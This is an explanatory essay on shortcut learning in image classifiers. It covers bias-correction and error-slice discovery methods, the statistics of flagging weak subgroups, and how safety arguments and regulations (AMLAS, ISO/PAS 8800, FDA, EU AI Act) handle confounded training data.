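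- **Group DRO** gives more weight to whichever combination the network handles worst.
- **RR-ClArC** estimates which direction in the network's features represents the cue, and penalises the network for responding to it.
- **CFKD** generates altered images that change the network's answer. An expert labels them, and those where only the cue has changed go into the training set.

These are the average accuracies over the four combinations of label and cue, when the methods that need cue labels had correct ones:

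| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 51% | 58% | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| Tumour in tissue, hospital (both classes skewed) | 55% | 63% | 73% | 81% | 79% |
| Tumour in tissue, hospital (one class skewed) | 75% | 82% | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Ovarian follicle stage, size | 73% | 83% | 79% | 80% | 84% |

No method did best in every test. CFKD was the most consistent, but Bender helped to develop it, and the "expert" was a second network trained on unbiased data, which a developer with a confounded dataset wouldn't have. The averages also don't show how CFKD did in its worst group, where it classified only 46% of the images correctly in the second row. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicles, where the natural imbalance was milder and it had 93 examples of each combination. With only eight of each, the network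 had usually memorised them already, so there was almost no error left to learn from.

Choosing between versions of a corrected model was equally difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the follicles, a related method removes the cue's direction from the features. The version chosen using the validation data scored 77%, but another version would have scored 81%.

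Rebalancing, last-layer retraining and Group DRO don't work if the confounder and the label always occur together. CFKD can in principle generate the missing images in which they occur separately, and its developers report that this reduced the bias even in such datasets. But the generator also learns from the confounded data, so somebody has to check that its images are realistic.

Most of these methods need a cue label for each image, or at least for a sample of images. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's labels in place of the correct ones, results mostly worsened, and on the follicles RR-ClArC fell to 69%, below the uncorrected model. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid labelling images by subtracting a known spurious feature's positive contribution from the class score, which barely changes ordinary test accuracy. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate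 Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set without the bias, and uses its outputs at several layers to guide a "student" trained on the full data. Someone still has to know that the small set is free of the bias, but in many cases the student did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data.

Müller and Berens corrected for one known cue at a time, and they warn that a model may switch to another cue once the first stops working. A developer should therefore repeat the audit, including the negative controls, on the corrected model.

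## Searching for subgroups where a model fails

A confounder that a data audit misses may still show up in the model's mistakes. For example, the pneumothorax detector that relied on chest drains missed many cases on films without a drain. Researchers call a subgroup with a shared property a slice, and have built many tools that search for slices where a model does badly.

### What counts as an error slice

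Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice by two conditions. First, the model's expected loss within the slice must exceed its expected loss over all the data by more than a chosen margin, ε:

E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

Second, the slice should be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can name. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer could satisfy the first condition alone by grouping all the misclassified images together, but would learn nothing new.

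Some researchers compare the error rate in the slice with the rate in the rest of the data instead of the overall rate, which matters when the slice is large. Suppose the error rate is 15% inside a slice and 5% outside it. If the slice is a tenth of the data, the overall rate is 6% and the slice exceeds it by 9 points. If the slice is four-fifths of the data, the overall rate is 13% and the excess is only 2 points. A developer who compared the slice with the overall rate and set ε at 5 points would miss a weakness that affects most patients.

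### Slices chosen in advance

The simplest approach is to list risky conditions and test each one. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tried this with a small pedestrian detector and 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset. Hüger used a language model to suggest conditions and kept six that simple software could tag: night, pedestrians close to vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each condition had a weight, and a frame's risk score was the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it.

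A critical failure was defined as a missed pedestrian in a frame with at least one of the six conditions. Of the 200 frames with the highest scores, 98.5% contained a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. But 634 of the 1,000 frames had none of the conditions, so a random sample could reach only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed pedestrians in every frame. The detector missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random frames (95.5%) than in the highest-scoring frames (87.3%).

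The likely reason is that three of the six tags came from the detector's own output. A frame where it detected no one could not count as crowded or as showing a pedestrian near a vehicle, so some of its worst failures got a score of zero. Hüger warns that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

Gannamaneni and colleagues get their tags from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP assigns each pedestrian the best-matching description on several predefined dimensions, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). A search algorithm then looks for combinations of tags for which the model being tested has a high error rate.

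CLIP's labels are often wrong for pedestrians in street scenes, and wrong labels make a weak slice look closer to average. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore correct the error rates. Let *b* be the share of "occluded" labels that are right and *a* the share of "not occluded" labels that are right:

true error rate when occluded = [*a* × (rate when labelled occluded) − (1 − *b*) × (rate when labelled not occluded)] / (*a* + *b* − 1)

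Suppose the detector misses 24% of the pedestrians labelled occluded and 12% of the others, with *b* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.9. The corrected rate is (0.9 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.12)/0.6, or 30%. The correction assumes the detector does equally well whether or not CLIP's label is right. The researchers found this isn't always true, which makes sense because a dim, distant figure is hard for both models. A more exact correction requires a lot of human labelling.

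Medical images often lack records of the patient or the equipment. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age group and image quality from the image and calibrates these predictions on a small set of images with true records. Using the predicted groups in five training methods on three datasets raised accuracy for the worst-performing group in 14 of 15 comparisons.

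The predicted groups are less reliable for measuring the size of a gap. When Li and colleagues grouped retinal photographs by their true records, the gap was 4.9 points, but CAPRA's groups overstated it at 19.0. On skin images, CAPRA's groups understated the gap at 10.8 points, when the true gap was 33.4.

### How Domino finds slices nobody listed

All these methods need somebody to name the attributes first. Slice discovery algorithms instead group the images themselves and leave the naming until afterwards. The best-known is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built in three steps:

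1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each held-out image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The same model can embed phrases, and an image and a phrase with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the images into groups. It assumes that each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
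3. **Describe.** For each group, Domino takes the average embedding and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder.

In the second step, the algorithm adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible. For each image, it adds up the following product over all groups, then maximises the sum of the logarithms of these totals:

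P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

The number γ sets how much the model's errors affect the way Domino groups images. At zero, Domino groups images only by what they show. As γ increases, the groups become closer to single types of error, such as all the false alarms.

For example, a bird detector trained mostly on birds against the sky may report birds in empty skies. Those pictures look alike and are labeled "no bird", but the detector predicts "bird" for them, so they fit well in a single group. Subtracting the average embedding of "no bird" pictures from the group's average embedding should leave something close to the embedding of the phrase "sky".

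To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each slice was weak because it was rare in training, its labels were noisy, or the label was correlated with something else. Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

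A crude baseline beat Domino on the slices caused by a correlation. The baseline just sorted the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This can work because a detector that mistakes skies for birds produces false positives that are mostly skies. Looking through the false positives and false negatives separately is therefore a sensible first step before using any tool.

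### Results on medical images

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested Domino on a shortcut much like the chest drains. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on films where tubes and other support devices mostly appeared in patients without a pneumothorax. On average, 57% of the ten most typical films in the best discovered slice came from the group the classifier had been set up to fail on. This rose to 64% when Domino also used records of how each film was taken.

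That is a modest improvement, because 47% of the classifier's errors came from that group anyway. The words that stood out in the discovered slice's reports, such as "tube" and "line", were more useful because they pointed directly to the cause. But Liu and colleagues had made the affected group 20% of every test set. In a separate experiment with wrong labels, the clustering was often unstable at 20% and improved at 30%.

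On real data, nobody knows the true slices. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used a version of Domino to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups and measured how well a network detected an enlarged heart in each. The network was about 90% accurate in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other conditions, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

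On skin images, they found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the network's accuracy was only 5%. But the clustering used the network's predictions, so it tends to group images that the network classified the same way. Cancer is rare in this collection, so almost any group of lesions that the network calls malignant will consist mainly of false alarms. If it had called all 738 lesions malignant, its accuracy would have been 17/738, or 2.3%. The low accuracy may therefore reflect little more than the network's many false alarms, although Bissoto and colleagues found that their groups matched visible features such as the lesion's colour and size. The same effect could explain part of the gap on chest X-rays.

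### Newer search methods

Later methods recover more of the known slices. Yu and colleagues' method selects images that have a high loss and are close neighbours in the embedding space. On Domino's benchmark, when a correlation caused the model's failures, 47% of the top ten images in the method's slices belonged to the known slice, compared with 36% for Domino. Both did better on rare slices, with 61% for Yu and colleagues' method and 53% for Domino.

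*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then choose the class from those concepts alone. It takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers and clusters the images by those concepts. In one test on waterbirds and landbirds photographed over water or land, 83% of its top ten images belonged to the known slices, compared with 62% for Domino.

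CB-SLICE's explanations can be more specific than "wrong background". The model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly. In one group that it misclassified, it had wrongly predicted "medium size", a label that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time. But CB-SLICE needs a label for every concept, and Konforti and colleagues included the background among the concepts. Their results show that CB-SLICE can pick a cue from a list, which is much easier than finding one that isn't on it.

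Object detectors need a different approach because they can find one pedestrian in a street photograph and miss another in the same photograph. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each detection separately, together with a surrounding region twice its size. In one example, a detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

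In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, a language model proposes hypotheses about where a model fails, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", partly from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, and the method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a benchmark of 21 object-detection subgroups defined by experts, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten matches were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags.

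The benchmark makes the search easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the 21 slices, so no unrelated errors could mislead the search. The method scores each hypothesis by the steepest rise in errors over many small windows of data, and some steep rises will occur by chance. A more conventional test did about as well, and it held up after correction for the number of hypotheses.

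### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Most benchmarks check whether an algorithm finds the right images. A developer also has to work out what those images have in common and whether the model fails on such images in general. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested these two steps with 15 computer science students and a model that recognised everyday objects.

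Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images and wrote hypotheses about where the model was failing. Some slices came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of images the model had got wrong. The researchers then looked for other images that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

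| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. More than a quarter of the testable hypotheses from its slices were still wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one would have collected data to fix a problem that didn't exist.

A slice that looked convincing was no more likely than average to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, close to the 61% for both algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out its successes. Suppose a model recognises 70% of trains, with or without snow, and so fails on 30 of 100 pictures of trains in snow. An algorithm that showed only 20 of those failures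 would make snow look like the problem.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose a model has an overall error rate of 5%. A slice of 100 images with 20 errors is plainly a problem, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in ten million slices. In a slice of ten images, 2 errors give the same 20% error rate but much weaker evidence. The probability of at least 2 errors is

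1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.086

or about 9%. If a developer checks 100 such slices and the model has no real weakness in any of them, about nine will still look this bad.

The threshold for flagging a slice therefore has to rise with the number of slices searched. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GH-ESD produced 102 slices and HiBug2 produced 3,666. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of slices tested. A slice of ten images would then need at least 5 errors to be significant with 102 slices, and at least 6 with 3,666. The slice with 20 errors in 100 would far exceed the threshold in either case.

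Strict thresholds miss real problems in small slices. If the true error rate in a slice is 20%, four times the average, ten images will contain 5 or more errors only about 3% of the time. Even ten images with no errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. In Hüger's data, only two of the 1,000 frames counted as night. A detector that failed on half of all night frames would still have a 25% chance of getting both right. Hüger's protocol still reports the result for such a slice, but notes that the evidence is weak.

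These calculations also assume that the slice was chosen without using the errors. Domino uses the errors to choose its slices, so those slices will have high error rates even if the errors are random. The remedy is to find slices in one part of the held-out data and count the errors in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

### When the shortcut makes no mistakes

A search for errors can only find a shortcut that causes some. Return to the made-up ruler example, with 500 malignant and 500 benign test pictures, and a model that calls a mole malignant whenever it sees a ruler. Suppose the share of malignant pictures with a ruler is the same as the share of benign pictures without one:

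| Share that fits the shortcut | Accuracy | Malignant without a ruler | Benign with a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 95% | 25 | 25 |
| 99% | 99% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns contain all the model's errors. At 95%, the two slices are easy to find. At 99%, someone would have to look at five missed cancers and notice that none of the images has a ruler. At 100%, the model makes no errors, so no algorithm could find a slice where it fails.

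The benchmarks don't cover datasets where the artefact and the label always occur together, as in the COVID-19 detectors trained on healthy children and infected adults. Eyuboglu and colleagues used correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, and in the ruler example 0.8 corresponds to a share of 90%, which leaves 100 counterexamples. Bissoto and colleagues added artificial artefacts to X-rays and put each artefact on half of the positive and half of the negative test films. The published recovery rates therefore can't be applied to a dataset with no counterexamples.

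Sometimes a dataset is missing just one combination of label and spurious feature. In the skin archive, only benign lesions had coloured patches beside them, so a search can't test the model on the patients most at risk, those with a melanoma next to a patch. The search could still find a warning sign, because one network did much worse on benign lesions without a patch than on those with one.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. A developer can reduce that risk by first counting the test images for each combination of label and recorded attribute, since a search can't reveal errors on a combination with no images. If nobody recorded the artefact, the developer can't make that count and has to rely on tests that don't need the model to make errors, such as negative controls.

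## Arguing that no important confounder was missed

After auditing the data and searching the model's errors, a developer still has to convince someone, usually a regulator or customer, that the model is safe to use. In fields such as aviation and rail, developers do this with a safety argument, which breaks a broad claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

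A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false, and the developer must answer it or accept it as a remaining doubt. In the pneumonia study, someone could have cited the network's high pooled AUC as evidence that it detects pneumonia well. An obvious defeater is that the network may have recognised the hospital. Testing on more films from the same two hospitals wouldn't answer this, but scoring the network within each hospital does, and it did much worse on that test.

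### Where the data come in

Hawkins and colleagues give a template for such arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Test results support the claim that the model performs well enough. A separate argument, the data sufficiency case, gives the reasons for trusting the data behind those results.

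The top claim of the data sufficiency case is that the data for development and testing are good enough. It depends on the claims that the developer has set the right requirements for the data and that the data meet them. AMLAS sorts the requirements under four headings. The examples in the third column below come from AMLAS, while the confounders in the last column are made up.

| Heading | What it covers | Example | A confounder that could still get through |
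|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data match the place of use | X-rays come from machine types A, B and C, which UK hospitals use | Machine A took most of the films of sick patients |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the expected conditions | Road images cover all times of day and several kinds of light | Most of the images with pedestrians are from daytime |
| Accuracy | Whether labels and records are right | At least three people agree on each satellite image of a bush fire | One satellite took nearly all the images of fires |
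| Balance | How the examples are distributed | A kidney dataset should not be 93.6% male | Half the patients are women, but most of the sick ones are men |

A dataset can meet all four kinds of requirement and still be badly confounded. Suppose a skin clinic takes 1,000 pictures with its own camera and labels them all correctly. Half of the moles are malignant, half of the pictures contain a ruler, and every combination appears at least 100 times. If 400 of the 500 rulers lie beside malignant moles, the presence of a ruler raises the odds that a mole is malignant from 1:1 to 4:1.

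AMLAS comes close to this problem in an example about overfitting. Developers add simulated images to real ones because dangerous situations are hard to record, so a larger share of the simulated images than of the real ones show danger. AMLAS warns that a model could fit the noise in the images, and it lists cross-validation among the remedies. But the simulator's artefacts predict danger across the whole dataset. Cross-validation wouldn't catch a model that had learned to recognise the simulator, because the held-out images contain the same artefacts.

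The template allows a better requirement. Balance can apply to features such as weather or gender as well as to classes, and developers must justify the types of requirement they choose. A developer could therefore add a requirement about combinations of features and classes, for example that no recorded detail of how a picture was taken may predict the label with an AUC above 0.55.

### What standards and regulators ask for

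For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard, and the first edition, from December 2024, is still current. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the specification's data requirements. Developers must analyse each dataset for "insufficiencies", find their root causes, work out whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. Confounding isn't on the list, but a link between the label and the background would count as an insufficiency if it made the model unsafe. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which applies the specification to driving data, includes completeness and independence among the properties a dataset should have.

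Countermeasures can introduce new confounders. In Hawkins's worked example, developers build a detector for British road signs from about 52,000 German images. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones, made partly with generative AI, and check a random sample by eye. The added images make the dataset more complete, but if some signs needed more of them than others, invisible traces of the generator would help to predict the sign.

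The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to describing this problem in its draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It describes bias as incorrect results that arise "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable, way" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). According to *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025), this includes a model that relies on correlations with no biologically plausible mechanism. The FDA recommends validating a device on data from sites that supplied no training data, and reporting performance by clinical site, acquisition equipment and other relevant confounding factors. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA gives the example of a model over-trained on images from one scanner or site, and acknowledges that bias may be difficult to eliminate completely.

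This guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations are non-binding. It was on the FDA's second-tier list of documents to finish in fiscal 2026. Finalising it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance on machine learning as concept papers, which are not law. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the first, which covers systems that assist a human. A second issue in 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human. In these papers, EASA asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. EASA began consulting on a more formal version in November 2025.

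Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must document where the data came from and any assumptions made about the data, look for biases that could affect health or safety, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The Act became law in 2024 but gave makers of medical devices until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay. The Act excludes military systems and affects cars and aircraft only through the rules for those industries.

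All four documents require or recommend searching the data for problems, but none requires proof that nothing was missed, which is sensible because no developer could provide it.

### Why the dataset can't prove that nothing is missing

As the ruler pictures showed, different causes can produce exactly the same data, and an unrecorded confounder can be one of them. Suppose malignant moles look slightly bluer than benign ones in a skin archive. Melanomas may contain more blue tones, or most of the melanoma pictures may have come from a specialist clinic whose camera adds a blue tint. If nobody recorded the clinic, nobody can determine which explanation is right by analyzing the files.

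Photographing the same moles with two cameras could establish whether the camera is a confounder, but it would not rule out others. Boland and colleagues argue that no one can track every possible shortcut in medical data because there are too many and hospitals keep records too inconsistently.

A claim that a large dataset has no unrecorded confounders is probably also false, given how many weakly correlated artefacts were found in the skin archive alone. A developer can instead argue that no remaining confounder is likely to make the model unsafe. Several narrower claims can support this argument, and each has a different main defeater.

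### The confounders on the list are under control

The easiest claim to support is that the developer has dealt with every confounder that someone has named. The evidence can be a matched test set, as in the hip fracture study, or an experiment that changes only the suspected cue, such as comparing images of the same moles with and without ink markings. Researchers have also controlled for named confounders in training data by rebalancing or reweighting it.

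The records may be wrong, which would damage the claim more than an incomplete list would, because the claim doesn't assume that the list is complete. Suppose the records mention only 80% of the rulers in the made-up data introduced at the start. The developer weights the pictures so that recorded rulers are equally common beside malignant and benign moles. Real rulers then appear in 48% of the weighted malignant pictures and 35% of the benign ones, so seeing a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.4. That is much better than 3, but the data still aren't balanced, and a check that uses the same records would miss this because it would count only the recorded rulers.

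Errors like this occur in practice. Some of the automatic chest drain labels were wrong, and the hip fracture records lacked the department for about a third of the films. A developer can answer the defeater by having people check a random sample of the records against the images, though this doesn't help with anything people can't see, such as a scanner's noise pattern.

### A search would probably have found the others

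A developer can also argue that the audit was thorough enough to find most confounders that weren't on the original list. That argument needs an estimate of how many the audit missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

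As an illustration, suppose that two auditors search a dataset separately. Anna finds 12 artefacts and Ben finds 10, with 8 on both lists. Ben therefore found two-thirds of Anna's artefacts. If he also found two-thirds of all the artefacts in the dataset, his 10 imply a total of 15:

total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14, so an estimated one remains. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a total of 17 would also be plausible.

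The calculation assumes that the auditors find artefacts independently and that every artefact is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Suppose the dataset has 8 obvious artefacts, such as rulers and ink, and 30 subtle ones. Both auditors find all 8 obvious ones. Anna also finds 4 of the subtle ones, and Ben finds 2 others. Their lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 38 and they have missed 24.

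The strongest defeater is that both auditors may miss the same artefacts, which makes the estimate of missed artefacts too low. This is especially likely when they have the same training and tools. If they instead divide the work, with one examining metadata and the other looking at images, their findings will overlap little and the estimate can be too high. A count also doesn't measure importance, since one missed artefact could be a harmless hair or the scanner that took every image of a sick patient.

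None of the dataset audits described earlier used capture–recapture. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet, a second person checked the first person's finds. That removes false alarms, but it can't show how many features both people missed. A separate search by the second person would have taken about another 13 hours and provided the overlap between two sets of finds that capture–recapture requires.

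Planting artefacts gives a more direct measure. Somebody outside the audit team makes a copy of the dataset, adds artefacts that correlate with the label, and doesn't tell the auditors what they are or how many there are. Suppose the auditors find 16 of 20 planted artefacts, a detection rate of 80%. If they also find 14 natural ones, the estimated natural total is 14/0.8, or 17.5, so they have probably missed three or four.

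Twenty planted artefacts give only a rough estimate of the share that an audit finds. Finding 16 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would mean that between one and eleven natural artefacts remain. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of artefacts, the auditors would have to plant at least 29 and find them all.

All of this assumes that natural artefacts are no harder to find than planted ones. People tend to plant things they can imagine, such as tags, stripes and watermarks, and the type of artefact seems to affect detection a great deal. For example, the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could reveal a hospital tag but not a blurred background. A developer should therefore report a separate detection rate for each type of artefact, including some that people can't see, because a single average could hide a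 type that the audit never detects.

Researchers have planted artefacts in training data many times, mostly to measure how well a tool works. Adebayo and colleagues did so to test explanation methods, and Eyuboglu and colleagues did so to test slice discovery methods. The same procedure could measure how well a particular team has audited a particular dataset, and a data sufficiency case needs that measurement.

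### A remaining confounder would have to be strong

Epidemiologists can't rule out unrecorded confounders either, so they often calculate how strong one would have to be to explain a result. A common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

As an illustration, suppose that people who work with a solvent get a disease three times as often as people who don't, which is a risk ratio (RR) of 3. Perhaps the solvent is harmless, and the workers just smoke more. Call *a* the number of times by which smoking multiplies the risk of the disease, and *b* the number of times by which smoking is more common among the workers. Smoking alone can then produce a risk ratio of at most

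*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The E-value is the strength that a confounder needs if *a* and *b* are equal. Writing E for both gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3, this is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. For example, if all the workers smoke but only 18% of other people do, and smoking multiplies the risk by 5.4, then the workers have 5.4 times the risk of a non-smoker and the others have 1.8 times on average, so the ratio is 3 even though the solvent does nothing. A confounder can have a weaker association with the exposure if it has a stronger effect on the risk, and vice versa. If smoking multiplied the risk by 10, it would need to be only 3.9 times as common among the workers as among other people.

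An E-value of 5.4 measures how strong a confounder a critic would have to propose to explain the association, but it doesn't rule one out. If the researchers have already adjusted for smoking and everything else known to have a large effect, another confounder that strong may be implausible.

The E-value is hard to apply to an image classifier because it concerns the effect of one exposure on one outcome, and a classifier has no such exposure. A developer could treat the model's alarm as the exposure and compare how often flagged and unflagged patients have the disease, but the alarm doesn't cause the disease. The association between them can be real in the data, but the E-value can't show whether it comes from the mole or from the ruler.

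This reassurance may not apply to training data either. A risk ratio above 5 is large for most causes of disease, but not for an artefact of data collection. In the pneumonia data, a film from Mount Sinai was 28 times as likely as one from NIH to have the pneumonia label, and a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Many weak cues can also add up, as the skin experiments suggested, so ruling out each one separately isn't enough.

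The formula from the pneumonia study gives a simpler bound for classifiers. A hidden yes-or-no cue can produce an AUC of 0.90 alone only if it is 80 percentage points more common among positive cases than among negative ones. However, this bound only rules out a model that uses nothing but that cue. A model that mostly uses real signs of disease could still rely on a much weaker cue and fail the patients for whom that cue is misleading.

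Drenkow and colleagues measured how far the AUC falls when an artificial mark misleads the model, which is closer to what is needed for a safety argument. A developer could use such results in reverse, by choosing the largest acceptable fall and reading off how predictive a hidden cue would have to be to cause it. None of the other audits described earlier came closer to applying such a calculation to training data. The main defeater is again that several cues may act together, because the experiment added only one.

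### Independently collected data agree

The claim is that the model performs about as well on data that other people collected elsewhere. AMLAS requires a separate verification dataset, which the developers don't see until they consider the model ready. The people who collect it should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. In Hawkins's road sign example, they add images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs.

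External tests have found problems that developers missed. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker had validated it internally, but it performed substantially worse when outside researchers tested it.

The main defeater is that the other sites may share the shortcut, as hospitals share the chest-drain shortcut. Data from independent people is not enough, because the process that produced the data also has to differ in the respect that matters. The developer has to state which respect that is.

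This claim is the most widely applied, and the FDA's draft would make it routine for medical devices. It is less often applied to the training data, which would mean training the same network separately on each source and testing whether every copy works on the other sources, as Zech and colleagues did with their two hospitals.

### Somebody is watching the model in use

Finally, a developer can argue that monitoring will catch a confounder that earlier checks missed. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the data management process to account for problems that appear after deployment. The FDA's draft encourages monitoring plans but wouldn't always require them. Lenz explains that devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as equivalent to an existing device, need a monitoring plan only if a special rule for that type of device requires one.

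A maker that finds a shortcut also needs a way to fix it. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a maker describes in advance. Such a plan lets the maker improve the model later without a new submission, according to MedTech Dive.

A serious weakness of monitoring is that missed cases often go unrecorded. If a model classifies a melanoma as a harmless mole, nobody may take a biopsy, and the cancer may not appear in the records until years later, at another hospital. Averages can also hide the failure. Suppose a fifth of patients with collapsed lungs have no drain, and the model's sensitivity for them is 60% instead of the expected 90%. Overall sensitivity is then only 6 points lower than expected, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. To detect the failure, the developer has to monitor patients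 without drains separately, which requires somebody to suspect already that the model relies on drains. Even when monitoring works, it detects the problem only after patients have been affected.

Several checks often miss the same confounders, so their miss rates can't simply be multiplied together. If three checks each missed a fifth of confounders independently, only 1 in 125 would get past all three. But a team that never thinks of the scanner will leave it off the list for matching, won't look for an outside hospital with a different scanner, and won't monitor performance by scanner, so for that confounder three checks are hardly better than one. A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the checks to different people, at least one of whom knows how the data were collected.

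### Is external testing enough?

Existing documents suggest different answers to whether a regulator should accept good external results alone or also require evidence of what the model uses. AMLAS always requires evidence of performance and robustness, but treats interpretability as a safety requirement only when a developer can link it to safety. ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, also requires tests that give confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties. A sign detector that responds to the scenery could meet every performance target without meeting that requirement.

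The argument for relying on external tests is that they measure what patients and drivers care about. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Evidence about a model's reasoning can also mislead, as some heatmaps and one driving model's written explanations did. Even good evidence about what a model detects isn't enough. Reinke and colleagues describe systems that had improved polyp detection in earlier tests, but a randomised trial in community practice found no improvement in detecting clinically important polyps.

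The chest drains are the best argument against relying on external testing, because a model that relies on them can pass an external test. Supporters of external testing can fairly reply that the test should have scored untreated patients separately. But designing that test required knowing about the drains, which a radiologist discovered by studying the model's mistakes. If a regulator looks only at overall results, nobody has a reason to study those mistakes.

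I think external testing should be the main evidence, but a regulator should also require an experiment for each plausible shortcut. Inking a mole or changing the ground under a vehicle shows whether the model responds to the cue, without anyone having to interpret a heatmap or the network's internal features. These experiments also cost much less than collecting data at a new hospital. They can't cover a cue that nobody has thought of, so the argument still depends on the quality of the search for cues. A developer who suspects a cue but can't test it should state the doubt in the safety argument and ask for a narrower approval, for example only for the scanner models in the external test.
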